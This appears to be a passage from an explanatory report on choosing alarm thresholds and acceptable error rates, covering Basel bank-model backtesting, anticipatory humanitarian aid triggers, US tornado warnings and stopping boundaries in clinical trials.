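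Most agencies haven't stated a probability, so an outsider has to infer it from their record. The threshold depends on the marginal case, so dividing total false alarms by total misses is the wrong way to infer it. For the invented trigger at the start of this report, which had 999 false alarms and 5 misses, that division would suggest that its owner considers a miss 200 times as bad as a false alarm. Assuming normal curves of equal width, a reading right at that trigger's threshold is 3.9 times as likely with the event as without it. With a base rate of one in 1,000, this means 258 false alarms per real event at the margin, although the average over all its alarms is only about 11 per hit.

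If a miss were only 24 times as bad as a false alarm, as in this example, the threshold would be much too low. Raising it to the right level would cut false alarms from 999 to about 172 and increase misses from 5 to about 15. The total cost over 100,000 periods, in the example's units, would fall from 3,719 to about 3,130.

With real data the estimate is rough. Taggart and colleagues found in simulations that dividing false alarms by misses can be badly misleading. They then applied the signal-detection method to two sets of real rain warnings issued at a stated 25% chance, which corresponds to a ratio of 3 to 1. They estimated ratios of about 3 for the automated forecasts and 8 for the official ones, whereas dividing false alarms by misses would give 0.7 and 3.0. They warn that the signal-detection method probably overestimates the ratio for events this rare, and neither forecasting system's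 probabilities were quite right. The estimate is therefore good enough to distinguish a ratio of 250 from one of 25, but not 8 from 5.

An implied ratio also doesn't prove that anyone weighs the two errors that way. The agency may have copied its threshold from somewhere with a different base rate, or never revised it after the response became cheaper. Its officials may well reject the ratio when they see it, which would give them a reason to change the threshold.

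## How three regimes fixed an acceptable rate of error

A threshold is much easier to judge when the people who set it have published the error rates they expected. Bank supervisors published theirs before their rule took effect. Humanitarian agencies agree with the donors who pay for the response on a tolerable share of false alarms. The US National Weather Service has a numerical target for false alarms, but its forecasters seem to have changed their threshold mainly in reaction to one terrible year.

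### Bank risk models: error rates computed in advance

In 1996 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, agreed to let banks use their own models to calculate the capital they need against trading losses. A model that understates risk lowers the capital a bank must hold, so supervisors wanted a way to catch poor models. The committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) set out the method. Each day the model estimates a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. A day with a larger loss is an "exception". A quarterly count covers the past 250 trading days, or about a year, and a sound model should average 2.5 exceptions per count.

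Here a false alarm means penalising a sound model, and a miss means passing a poor one. The Committee calculated the chance of each for every possible threshold, and the table shows some of the results. A "97% model" is one whose loss estimate covers 97% of days instead of 99%.

| Reject the model at | Sound model rejected | 98% model passed | 97% model passed | 95% model passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
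| 3 or more exceptions | 45.7% | 12.2% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| 5 or more | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| 7 or more | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 or more | 0.03% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 19.5% |

If trading results follow a normal curve, a 99% model's loss estimate is almost 25% larger than a 97% model's, so the seemingly small difference in coverage leaves a large capital shortfall.

The Committee said it rejected a single threshold because no row of the table has low numbers all the way across. It created three zones. Up to four exceptions is green, and nothing happens. Five to nine is yellow, and the multiplier that converts the model's estimate into a capital requirement rises from 3 to between 3.40 and 3.85, in steps with the number of exceptions, unless the bank can show that its model is sound. Ten or more is red, and the supervisor should automatically raise the multiplier to 4.

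The Committee chose the steps to roughly correct the model's error. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the model covers only 98% of days. On a normal curve, the 99% loss is about 1.14 times the 98% loss, so a multiplier of 3 should become about 3.4. The Committee also accounted for real markets having more extreme days than a normal curve predicts.

Small penalties make sense at the lower end of the yellow zone because the evidence there is weak. A model with 97% coverage produces exactly five exceptions in 10.9% of years and a sound model does so in 6.7%, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.6. At seven exceptions, the ratio is about 15. A small penalty lets a supervisor act sooner because a false alarm does less harm. If the only penalty were large, the supervisor would have to wait for strong evidence.

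The yellow zone begins at five exceptions a year, the lowest number for which a sound model has at least a 95% chance of producing that many or fewer. A sound model has five or fewer exceptions in 95.9% of years, but years with exactly five already fall in the yellow zone. A sound model therefore ends up in the yellow or red zone in 10.8% of years, or about one in nine, which is roughly twice the 5% error rate conventional in medicine.

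A supervisor also can't learn from the table what share of the flagged models are sound, because that depends on how common poor models are. Suppose one bank in ten has a 97% model and the others have sound models. Then 53% of results with five or more exceptions come from sound models, compared with about 1% of results with ten or more. This is a good reason to let banks contest a yellow result but not normally a red one.

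### When every bank's alarm went off at once

The Committee's calculation assumes that an exception on one day doesn't make an exception on another day more likely. That assumption failed in March 2020, when markets crashed at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Abboud, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash*, counted 57 exceptions at nine of the most important US banks in the first quarter of 2020, an average of 6.3 each. Without intervention, the higher multipliers would have added $3.3 billion to US banks' capital requirements, making up 9% of the total for market risk.

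US regulators first let banks cap their multipliers at their end-of-2019 values. They then collected data on the causes and excluded every exception between 6 and 27 March from the count. They still counted exceptions outside those dates, which mostly came from month-end accounting adjustments or from risks particular to one bank.

European supervisors used different methods for the same purpose. Britain's bank supervisor, the PRA, let banks offset the increase by reducing a separate requirement for risks that their models leave out (*Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach*, 2020). It ended this relief in September. Under its *Update to the temporary approach to VAR back-testing exceptions* (2020), banks then had to apply to exclude exceptions, and only those that did not result from a deficient model qualified. The ECB (2020), which supervises the largest banks in the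 euro area, lowered a different part of the multiplier to compensate.

Abboud and colleagues tested whether these were false alarms by running several standard risk models on a simple mix of shares, Treasury bonds and corporate bonds. The best model had six exceptions in the quarter and the worst had eleven. The banks' models did about as well as the best of these on much more complicated portfolios, which suggests that market conditions caused the exceptions. The researchers acknowledge that banks tend to set their loss estimates cautiously, which may have kept the banks' counts down. The researchers were also Federal Reserve staff assessing a decision in which the Federal Reserve took part.

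The 1996 document had already said that a sudden change in markets could produce ten exceptions with a single cause, and that supervisors might then respond differently, though only in "the most extraordinary circumstances". It did not set a test for such circumstances, and US regulators capped the multipliers before they had collected the evidence. They had a good reason to hurry, because they feared that banks facing higher requirements in the middle of a crash would lend and trade less, making the downturn worse. A false alarm would have done far more harm in March 2020 than in a quiet year, but the multipliers in the table don't vary with market conditions.

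### The backtesting rule today

The zones still have the same boundaries. The Basel Committee's *MAR32 Internal models approach*, part of a revised set of rules for trading risk, renames the yellow zone amber and raises the multiplier from 1.50 to as much as 2.00, the same maximum increase of one-third as before. Banks must now count exceptions twice, once using actual losses and once using the losses they would have made by holding the previous day's positions, and the higher count applies.

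The revised rules also test each trading desk. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year must stop using its model and switch to a standard formula, which is usually more conservative. This threshold is lenient. The Basel Committee's *MAR99 Application guidance*, which reprints the 1996 probabilities, shows that a model with only 95% coverage has a 52% chance of staying within 12 exceptions. A second limit, 30 exceptions against a less extreme loss estimate, may catch some of the inaccurate models that pass the first. But losing the model is a much harsher penalty than a higher multiplier, so it is reasonable to require more evidence.

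Countries have been slow to adopt the revised rules. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) says that Canada and Japan had applied them by mid-2024. The EU postponed them twice, to January 2027, and Britain expects to apply the part on internal models in 2028. The United States published a new proposal in March 2026 without a start date. *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that risk managers expect only a few desks to use internal models even after the latest changes, so the desk-level trigger may apply to few desks.

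The Commission's document also describes a related trigger that seems to have fired too easily. It compares the daily profits and losses from a desk's risk model with those from the bank's main pricing systems, and a desk that fails must stop using its model. Several desks failed even though their models may not have been at fault. The Commission's remedy was to keep the test for three years as a monitoring tool, with no effect on capital. This is a sensible way to treat an indicator that nobody yet trusts, because supervisors can still collect a record of its alarms.

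### Humanitarian aid: a tolerable share agreed with funders

Aid agencies traditionally raise money after a disaster. Red Cross societies and UN agencies now also release some money beforehand, when a forecast of a flood, drought or storm crosses an agreed threshold. They call this anticipatory action. A plan names the forecast, the threshold, the actions and the budget, and a donor or emergency fund commits the money in advance. When the trigger fires, staff can start work without first writing an appeal.

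If the disaster doesn't come, the agencies have "acted in vain", their term for a false alarm. To choose a threshold, planners compare old forecasts with what happened. For each possible threshold, they work out how many disasters the trigger would have caught and what share of its alarms would have been in vain. Disaster managers and funders then decide what share they can accept. There is no formula for this step, and if the forecasts are poor, they may have no good option.

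For a funder, the tolerable share of false alarms depends largely on the budget. Suppose a plan covers floods that occur once in five years on average, and its trigger catches 80% of them. If a third of its alarms are false, the fund should expect to pay out 1.2 times in five years. That rises to 1.6 payouts if half are false, and 3.2 if three-quarters are. A donor who budgets for one payout every five years has in effect ruled out a sensitive trigger.

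The choice of action matters as much as the forecast. In a pilot in Uganda, the Red Cross set a separate trigger for each action, based on how willing managers were to take it in vain. It also considered how long each action would remain useful. Families can store water-purification tablets for months, so an alarm that prompts their distribution still counts as a hit if the flood arrives two weeks later than forecast. The same delay would make the alarm false for an evacuation that ended after three days.

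Some actions are useful even if no flood comes, which lowers the threshold for acting further. Suppose that distributing supplies costs 10 and would prevent losses of 25 in a flood. The agency should act when the chance of a flood is above 40%, by the ordinary cost-loss rule. Now suppose that without a flood, the supplies are still worth 6 to the families who have them. Acting in vain then wastes only 4, and the threshold falls to (10 − 6)/(25 − 6), or about 21%. Cash for poor families, clean drains and vaccinated livestock are all of some use without a flood. But an agency can take this reasoning too far. If it would distribute the supplies at any time, it doesn't need a forecast. Money spent on a false alarm also may not be available for the next flood.

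In 2020, UN agencies had a plan with two thresholds for floods on the Jamuna river in Bangladesh. They would get ready if a forecast gave more than a 50% chance of a flood of a size that occurs about once in five years, and start helping people once a shorter-range forecast showed the river rising well above its danger level. Forecasts reached the first threshold on 4 July, and the UN's emergency fund released $5.2 million. The World Food Programme sent about 23,000 households 4,500 taka each (roughly $53), and severe flooding followed in mid-July.

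Economists later surveyed families who had received the money and similar families who hadn't. Recipients were 36% less likely to have gone a day without eating during the flood. They weren't chosen at random, so part of the gap may have other causes. The result is evidence that early cash works, which helps to justify a sensitive trigger. It isn't enough to judge whether 50% was the right threshold, because one correct alarm is almost no evidence of how often the same trigger would give false alarms.

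### Tornado warnings: a threshold that moved after a disaster

US tornado warnings have a much longer record. Brooks and Correia followed them from 1986 to 2016, using the same definitions throughout even though the official ones changed. The table gives their results for selected years.

| Year | Warned before touchdown | Warned only after touchdown | Never warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 26% | 8% | 66% |
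| 1995 | 53% | 7% | 40% |
| 2006 | 66% | 8% | 26% |
| 2011 | 70% | 9% | 21% |
| 2014 | 47% | 12% | 41% |
| 2016 | 50% | 14% | 36% |

Much of the early improvement came from a better indicator. In the early 1990s the Weather Service installed a new network of Doppler radars, and its forecasters got better at telling which storms were tornadic. Later in the decade they also seem to have lowered their threshold for issuing a warning, and they caught many more tornadoes with barely any change in the false alarm ratio. The ratio fell only slowly throughout this period, to about 75% in 2008–11.

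In 2012, the hit rate, the false alarm ratio and the lead time of tornado warnings all dropped. Some of the deadliest tornadoes in decades had struck the previous spring, including one that killed about 160 people in Joplin, Missouri. Official reviewers called for fewer false alarms because they believed people had stopped taking warnings seriously. In response, forecasters issued fewer warnings and shortened them, typically from 45 minutes to 30.

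Brooks and Correia argue convincingly that the threshold moved. When they plotted each year's hit rate against its false-positive rate, the years after 2011 lay on roughly the same curve as those just before, but nearer the strict end, so forecasters had become no worse at recognising dangerous storms. The tornadoes hadn't become much harder to predict either, since the change in their strength explains less than a tenth of the fall in the hit rate. Severe thunderstorm warnings, which had not come under the same pressure, showed little or no change in 2012. One weakness is that the researchers had to assume that one in ten of the storms forecasters considered produced a tornado, because nobody counts the storms that were considered but got no warning. They say that a different figure would change the numbers but not the pattern.

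The reason the threshold moved is less certain. Brooks and Correia infer the motive from the timing and the reviews rather than from an instruction to forecasters, and they call the new emphasis on false alarms "apparent".

### What the change cost

On a simple average of the yearly figures, forecasters warned of 66% of tornadoes before touchdown in 2008–11 but only 53% in 2012–16. In a year with 1,200 tornadoes, that drop means about 150 more arrive without advance warning. For tornadoes with an advance warning, the average lead time fell from 18.8 minutes in 1986–2011 to 15.6.

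Brooks and Correia don't give a false alarm ratio for the later years. But their model implies that when the ratio is near 75%, the hit rate falls about twice as fast as the ratio, and they find the record consistent with this. A fall of 13 percentage points in the hit rate would therefore go with a fall of 6 or 7 points in the ratio, to just under 70%. If each tornado needs one warning, that is about six false alarms avoided for each advance warning lost. On this rough estimate, the old threshold is better if a missed tornado is more than six times as bad as a false alarm.

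The average loss may have been milder than that. Most of the additional misses were weak tornadoes, and the hit rate for strong ones fell much less. The lost minutes may also have mattered little, since earlier research by Simmons and Sutter found that lead times beyond about 15 minutes did little or nothing to reduce deaths. However, the average lead time of 15.6 minutes includes many tornadoes with less than 15, and for those a few minutes could matter.

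More recent figures suggest that the stricter threshold has lasted. Bewley and colleagues found that the agency has usually met its false alarm goal. *The Awful State of the National Weather Service's Storm Warning Program* (Mike Smith Enterprises Blog, 2025), by a longtime critic, quotes an outside evaluation that found the agency had consistently fallen short of its goal for detecting tornadoes. One would expect both results if the threshold were too high for the agency's own targets.

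The Weather Service's targets may not be achievable together. It has separate goals for the hit rate, the false alarm ratio and lead time, and Sherburn, Nagele and Treadway (2024) point out in *Warning Performance Analytics through the Lens of a Tornado's Lifecycle* that these goals are the same for tornadoes of any strength. With a given indicator, forecasters can reduce the false alarm ratio only by accepting a lower hit rate. Brooks and Correia recommend setting those two goals together and tracking forecasting skill separately, so that a change of threshold isn't mistaken for a change in skill.

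### Comparing the three tolerances

The Basel figure of 10.8% is a false-positive rate, the share of accurate models that set off the trigger. The tornado goal of 71% is a false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that are false. The gap between them therefore doesn't show that bank supervisors are stricter about false alarms than tornado forecasters. If one bank in ten has a 97% model and the rest have accurate ones, the Basel trigger's false alarm ratio is 53%, which a humanitarian donor might also accept. A fair comparison would also have to account for the response to an alarm, which ranges from a modest increase in capital to half an hour sheltering in a basement.

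The Basel Committee could compute its error rates beforehand, without a history of failed models, because it knew that a sound model should have an exception on 1% of days. Flood and tornado forecasters have no such definition of a normal day, so they have to estimate their errors from past events. For rare floods the record is short, and a negotiated tolerance may be based on only a few cases.

Publishing the numbers also makes departures from them easier to see. In March 2020 anyone could compare what supervisors did with what the rule required, and the supervisors had to explain themselves. The threshold for tornado warnings changed without any announced number, so Brooks and Correia had to reconstruct the change from 31 years of warnings.

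None of the three regimes derived its threshold from the costs of both errors. The Basel Committee balanced the probabilities of the errors, and its document contains no estimate of the cost of wrongly penalising a bank or of trusting a bad model. Donors know what a false alarm costs them, but the families who suffer from a missed alarm have less say in the negotiation. Brooks and Correia wrote in 2018 that they knew of no work estimating the costs of the two errors for tornado warnings, six years after forecasters had begun trading one for the other.

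## Checking repeatedly without multiplying false alarms: stopping boundaries in clinical trials

The Basel Committee's 10.8% is the chance that a single count of 250 trading days puts a sound risk model in the yellow or red zone. Supervisors repeat the count, and over five separate years a sound model has about a 44% chance of being put in one of those zones at least once. That is tolerable when the penalty is a temporary, somewhat higher capital requirement. But a clinical trial usually ends in one conclusion, which doctors may follow for decades, so medical statisticians needed ways to check results repeatedly without raising the overall chance of a false alarm.

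### How monitors judge an unfinished trial

In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients by chance to a new treatment or to a comparison, usually a placebo or the existing treatment. They summarise the result in a test statistic, *z*, which is the difference between the two groups divided by its standard error (roughly, the size of difference that chance alone would typically produce). If the treatment does nothing, *z* falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 5% of the time. By convention, researchers treat a result outside that range as evidence of a real effect.

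A false alarm for benefit is a positive result from a treatment that doesn't work. Statisticians call the 5% false-positive rate the type I error and split it into 2.5% for apparent benefit and 2.5% for apparent harm. They call the hit rate power, meaning the chance of a positive result if the treatment works as well as the designers hoped. Designers often plan for enough patients to reach 90% power.

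*Lecture 4*, University of Washington course slides on monitoring trials, begins with a trial of whether AZT stops pregnant women from passing HIV to their babies. The researchers had planned for 636 mothers and infants. After 363 births with known results, 13 babies in the AZT group had HIV, against 40 in the placebo group, and *z* was 4.03. Continuing the trial would mean giving more women a placebo, but stopping it would leave doctors to rely on 57% of the planned data.

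A data monitoring committee considers such questions. It typically has three to nine outside experts, including doctors, one or two statisticians and an ethicist, and meets once or twice a year. The committee advises the trial's sponsor, who makes the final decision but almost always follows the advice. Nobody running the trial should see the interim results. *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft international guideline published by the FDA, the US drug regulator, gives one reason. If doctors and patients heard of a disappointing early result, they might take it as proof that the treatment had failed. Doctors might then enrol fewer patients, or patients might drop out.

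### Why five looks turn 5% into 14%

Suppose the committee looks at the results five times, at even intervals, and declares an effect whenever *z* is outside ±1.96. In 1969 Armitage, McPherson and Rowe showed how quickly repeated looks raise the chance of a false alarm. The table gives the chance that a useless treatment causes at least one.

| Number of looks | Evenly spaced looks at one trial | The same number of unrelated tests |
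|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 10.7% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 19.3% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 64.2% |

Five independent tests at the 5% level would give a false-positive rate of 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. The rate for five looks at a single trial is lower because each look includes all the patients from earlier looks, so a result that wasn't significant at one look is likely to remain so at the next. The spacing of the looks matters for the same reason. If the committee looks after 10 patients and then after 10,000, the two results are almost independent, and the false-positive rate is close to 9.8% rather than the 8.3% for two equally spaced looks.

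No number of repeated looks at the data is safe without adjusting the threshold. A researcher who could recruit patients indefinitely and kept checking would be certain to get a *z* beyond 1.96 eventually, even if the drug had no effect.

Repeated looks do even more harm to readers of the published results. Suppose one in ten of the treatments that reach trials works, and trials have 90% power. About 20% of the trials that favour the treatment are false alarms with a single look, compared with about 40% with five looks that each use a threshold of 1.96.

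The obvious remedy is a stricter threshold at each look. Testing at the 1% level five times gives an overall false-alarm rate of 3.3%, which is lower than it needs to be. Statisticians have proposed several sets of thresholds, or stopping boundaries, that bring the overall rate to exactly 5%. They differ mainly in how much harder it is to stop early than late.

### Three boundaries for five looks

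The table shows how far *z* must be from zero, in either direction, for the trial to stop at each of five evenly spaced looks.

| Look | Share of planned data | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Haybittle-Peto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.41 | 4.56 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 40% | 2.41 | 3.23 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.41 | 2.63 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.41 | 2.28 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.41 | 2.04 | 1.99 |

Pocock's method, from 1977, uses the same threshold at every look. For five looks, the threshold is a *z* of 2.41, which a useless treatment has a 5% chance of exceeding at least once. Its weakness is that a trial that finishes with a *z* of 2.2 counts as a failure, even though the same data would have counted as a success if nobody had looked earlier. Pocock himself later recommended against the method.

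O'Brien and Fleming's boundary, published two years later, starts very high and falls with each look. It is easiest to understand as a constant threshold on a different scale. If *t* is the share of the planned data collected so far, then *z*√*t* behaves like a running total of the treatment's lead. With five planned looks, the trial stops when this total reaches 2.04. At the first look *t* is 0.2, so *z* must reach 2.04/√0.2, or 4.56. If the treatment has no effect, *z* lands that far from zero in only about one in 200,000 trials. At the final look *t* is 1, so the threshold is 2.04, close to the ordinary 1.96.

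Haybittle suggested in 1971 that trials should stop early only when *z* is beyond 3, and use the ordinary threshold of 1.96 at the end. This rule is simple enough for a committee to remember, but its overall false-positive rate is slightly too high. In *Some group sequential trials from industry over the last 30 years*, Anderson, Zhao and colleagues (2023) give the rate as 5.25% for a trial with evenly spaced looks. Designers can correct this by raising the final threshold slightly, to about 1.99 for five looks.

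The sudden drop at the end can produce what the University of Washington slides call a "reversal of fortune". Suppose *z* is 2.9 at the fourth look, so the trial continues, and then falls to 2.1 at the fifth. The trial now counts as a success even though the evidence has become weaker. This can't happen with the O'Brien-Fleming boundary, because a trial that was below the line at one look can cross it later only if its running total has grown. The O'Brien-Fleming boundary is the steepest falling boundary with this property.

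The AZT result was beyond all three thresholds. With 57% of the data in, the O'Brien-Fleming value is about 2.7.

### What each boundary costs

For a given number of patients, looking early always reduces a trial's power, which is highest when designers keep the entire false-positive allowance for the final test. To look early and keep the same power, they must plan for more patients.

The University of Washington slides give the sample size needed for 90% power to detect a treatment effect of 5 units on a measurement with a standard deviation of 14 among patients. Without interim looks, the trial needs 165 patients in each group. With four looks, it needs 168 under an O'Brien-Fleming-type boundary and 195 under a Pocock-type boundary. The table also includes the Haybittle-Peto boundary and the chances of stopping early, under the same assumptions.

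| Four evenly spaced looks | Haybittle-Peto | O'Brien-Fleming type | Pocock type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients planned per group | 166 | 168 | 195 |
| Chance of stopping at the first look | 8% | 0.3% | 27% |
| Chance of stopping by the halfway look | 26% | 26% | 58% |
| Chance of stopping before the final look | 46% | 69% | 78% |
| Average patients per group | 133 | 128 | 115 |

In the last four rows, the treatment is assumed to work as well as hoped. The Pocock boundary then requires the fewest patients on average, despite having the largest planned size, because so many trials stop early. If the treatment does nothing, nearly every trial runs to the end, and Pocock's boundary requires 27 more patients per group than O'Brien-Fleming's. A sponsor also has to fund the planned size before anyone knows which case applies.

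O'Brien-Fleming seems better for a large trial meant to settle a question. With 2% more patients, the trial has a 69% chance of finishing early if the treatment works as well as hoped. The boundary is also hardest to cross early in the trial, when the data are least reliable and staff may still be learning the protocol. Anderson and colleagues, most of them statisticians at the drug company Merck, say that regulators often prefer this type for the final trials before approval. They consider Pocock's type useful in early-stage research, where a company with little prior information mainly wants to decide quickly whether to continue.

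Freedman and Spiegelhalter explain the difference between the O'Brien-Fleming and Pocock boundaries in Bayesian terms. Someone who starts out strongly doubting that the treatment has any effect, and updates that belief as results arrive, will stop at roughly the O'Brien-Fleming values, while someone whose initial doubt is weak will stop at roughly Pocock's. Choosing between them therefore partly means deciding how much early evidence it should take to change one's mind.

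Under any boundary, stopping a trial early also tends to make the reported effect too large, because trials stop when the results look unusually good, and part of an unusually good result is often luck. E20 recommends that sponsors plan in advance to use estimates that correct for this. A shorter trial also provides less information about side effects, which no boundary can correct.

### Spending the false-positive rate like a budget

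The original Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming boundaries require designers to fix the number of looks in advance and space them evenly. In practice, committees meet when their members are free, and patients may join faster or slower than planned. In 1983 Lan and DeMets solved this by having designers choose a spending function, which sets how much of the permitted false-positive rate, α, the trial may have used by the time it has collected a share *t* of its planned information. That amount starts at zero and reaches α at the end of the trial.

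Two spending functions are common. For a budget of 2.5% in one direction, the O'Brien-Fleming type is

α(*t*) = 2[1 − Φ(2.2414/√*t*)]

where Φ gives the share of a normal curve that lies below a value. The Pocock type is

α(*t*) = 0.025 × ln(1 + 1.718*t*)

Halfway through a trial, the first has spent only 0.15 percentage points of the 2.5 available, and the second has spent 1.55.

At each look, a statistician calculates *t*, reads off the total false-alarm probability permitted by that point, and sets the boundary to use up whatever earlier looks have not. The calculation depends on the times of earlier looks but not later ones, so nobody has to schedule looks in advance. If the committee meets an extra time, that look uses some of the permitted probability, and later boundaries become slightly stricter.

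The timing must not depend on the results, however. If a committee sees a *z* just short of the boundary and decides to meet again in two weeks instead of six months, it adds an analysis when chance alone is more likely to push *z* over the boundary, and the guarantee no longer holds. So it is still wise to write down a schedule. E20 allows small departures from it, such as moving an analysis to fit a committee's meeting dates.

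The share *t* can also be hard to know. In many trials it is the number of patients so far divided by the number planned. In a trial that measures survival, it depends instead on the number of deaths, and designers may misjudge how many to expect. For example, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which tested drugs for irregular heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack, counted sudden deaths and cardiac arrests. Its monitors first expected 425 of these events and later only 300. This change raised the 48 events that had occurred by April 1989 from 11% to 16% of the expected total, so the monitors could use more of the budget at that look.

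### One trial through three looks

The University of Washington slides apply the budget to a survival trial that will end after 200 deaths, with looks at 58, 110 and 200 deaths. The table uses made-up death counts to show what a committee would decide. With groups of equal size, *z* is roughly the difference in deaths between the groups divided by the square root of total deaths so far. At the first look, *z* is (37 − 21)/√58, or 2.10.

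| Look | Deaths with placebo | Deaths with treatment | *z* | O'Brien-Fleming type | Pocock type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 deaths | 37 | 21 | 2.10 | Spent 0.003%; boundary 4.00; continue | Spent 1.01%; boundary 2.32; continue |
| 110 deaths | 68 | 42 | 2.48 | Spent 0.25%; boundary 2.81; continue | Spent 1.66%; boundary 2.35; stop for benefit |
| 200 deaths | 115 | 85 | 2.12 | Spent 2.5%; boundary 1.97; benefit shown | Already stopped |

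At the first look, *t* is 58/200, or 0.29. The O'Brien-Fleming type of function allows a false-alarm chance of about 0.003% by then, which is the chance that a useless treatment gives a *z* above 4.00. To stop, the committee would need about 45 deaths with placebo and 13 with treatment. The Pocock type allows 1.01% by then, so 38 deaths against 20 would be enough.

At the second look *t* is 0.55, and the O'Brien-Fleming total rises to 0.25%. A computer calculates the boundary, 2.81, that gives a useless treatment a 0.25% chance of crossing at either of the first two looks. The result of 2.48 is below the boundary, so the trial continues. The same result would be enough to stop the trial under the Pocock type.

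The O'Brien-Fleming trial also finds a benefit at the end, but only after another 90 deaths. Forty-seven of them were in the placebo group, and some of these patients might have lived had the trial stopped earlier, if the treatment is as good as it seemed. But the extra data give a more realistic estimate of the benefit. The treatment group had 38% fewer deaths than the placebo group at the second look, and 26% fewer by the end.

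The choice of boundary can also change a trial's conclusion. If one death at the second look had been in the treatment group instead of the placebo group, *z* would have been 2.29 and the Pocock trial would have continued. Its final boundary would then have been 2.25, so it would have failed with a final *z* of 2.12. The O'Brien-Fleming trial would have succeeded with the same patients. So designers must choose the spending function before they see any results, or they could pick whichever one gives the answer they want.

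### When the treatment may be doing harm

The boundaries so far are symmetrical, so the committee needs as much evidence to stop for harm as for benefit. The cost-loss rule gives a reason to require less evidence for harm. A false alarm for benefit could lead doctors to prescribe a useless treatment to thousands of people. A false alarm for harm usually means giving up a treatment that does nothing, while a miss means the treatment keeps injuring patients in the trial.

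In the example, designers could use an O'Brien-Fleming-type boundary for benefit and a Pocock-type boundary for harm. At the first look, the trial would stop for harm if 38 of the 58 deaths were in the treatment group, but for benefit only if about 45 were in the placebo group. A treatment that worked as well as hoped from the start would have roughly a one in 40,000 chance of crossing the harm boundary at that look. The risk of wrongly stopping for harm is greater for an operation that causes some deaths early and saves more lives later.

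CAST shows why a trial needs a harm boundary even when its investigators expect only benefit. The investigators were sure the drugs could only help, so they proposed testing for benefit alone, with a 5% false-positive rate. The monitoring board recommended cutting this to 2.5% and later added 2.5% for harm. The trial then crossed the harm boundary. When the researchers continued with the one drug that still looked promising, they allowed a 5% false-positive rate for harm and kept 2.5% for benefit.

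A looser harm boundary doesn't weaken the evidence for a treatment that succeeds. The false-positive rate that regulators worry about is the chance of approving a useless treatment, and stopping some trials for harm can only reduce it.

### When the trial is unlikely to succeed

A futility boundary is for stopping a trial that is unlikely to show a benefit. The treatment may be harmless, but continuing would spend money and occupy patients who could join a more promising study. Anderson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of lower boundary. Designers set a harm boundary so that a treatment with no effect would rarely cross it, and a futility boundary so that a treatment that works as hoped would rarely cross it.

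Committees often judge futility by conditional power, the chance that the trial will end in success given the results so far. This chance depends heavily on the assumption made about the remaining patients. Suppose there had been 57 deaths with placebo and 53 with treatment at the second look in the example. To succeed under the O'Brien-Fleming-type boundary, the treatment's lead of 4 would have to grow to 28 over the next 90 deaths. If the treatment performs from then on as the designers hoped when they planned the trial for 90% power, the chance of this is about 37%. If the current trend continues, the chance is about 1.5%. A committee should therefore agree beforehand which assumption it will use.

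A rule to stop at that look whenever the lead is 4 or less would end about 65% of trials of useless treatments. It would also end about 2% of trials of treatments that work as hoped, and most of those would have failed anyway. This is a very good trade-off if the benefit appears early, but if a treatment takes months to work, a futility rule may end the trial before the benefit shows. Anderson and colleagues recommend considering a harm boundary for such cases, since a result showing no effect won't cross it. Their examples leave out the lower boundary at the last interim look because all the patients have enrolled by then, so stopping saves less.

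A futility rule also lowers the chance of a false alarm, because it stops some trials of useless treatments that would later have crossed the boundary for benefit by luck. If the rule is binding, designers use this to make the boundary for benefit slightly easier to cross. The committee must then obey the rule, because continuing past it and later declaring success would raise the false-positive rate above the planned limit. If the rule is non-binding, designers set the boundary for benefit as though there were no futility rule, so the committee can ignore it without exceeding that limit.

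Making a futility rule non-binding seems clearly preferable when the rule is mild. The rule in the example would lower the false-positive rate for benefit only slightly, from 2.5% to about 2.4%, so a designer who refuses to count on that reduction loses almost nothing. A harsher rule would lower the rate more, but the committee would also be more likely to want to override it, for example because the treatment had unexpectedly few side effects.

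By contrast, a committee can always continue a trial that has crossed the boundary for benefit without increasing the false-positive rate, and may want to if side effects are still unclear. But if it stops a trial before the boundary is crossed and claims success, the calculated false-positive rate no longer holds.

### Current guidance from regulators

E20 comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards. The draft covers trials with changes planned from the start in response to interim results, including early stopping. Designers can choose their stopping boundary, but it must control the false-positive rate, and they must justify both the boundary and the timing of the looks.

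The draft is mostly cautious about early stopping. The first interim analysis should come late enough to provide adequate information on side effects, especially for vaccines and for drugs that people with milder conditions will take for years. Early stopping is more common when there is a strong ethical reason for it, as in trials that measure survival, and the evidence should usually be highly persuasive in both effect size and statistical strength. Results continue to arrive while staff check the interim data, so sponsors should report both the analysis that led to stopping and a second one that includes all the data collected by the end. The draft generally recommends non-binding rules for stopping a trial for futility.

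Trade groups have given the draft a mixed reception. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, quotes one industry comment that many of the draft's considerations apply just as much to ordinary trials. ACRO, which represents contract research organisations, welcomed the draft and said the lack of an international guideline had been a hurdle. This matters less for stopping boundaries than for newer designs because, according to the draft, a carefully planned interim look may add minimal uncertainty.

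The ICH endorsed the draft E20 guideline for consultation on 25 June 2025. In June 2026 its assembly adopted only one final guideline, an annex on good clinical practice, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026). The assembly was due to meet again in November, so anyone designing a trial should check whether E20 has since become final. The draft doesn't replace existing regional guidance, which in the United States is the FDA's November 2019 guidance on adaptive designs. According to Pink Sheet's *Adaptive Clinical Trials*, the FDA guidance allows a monitoring committee's recommendations to depart from the planned algorithm.

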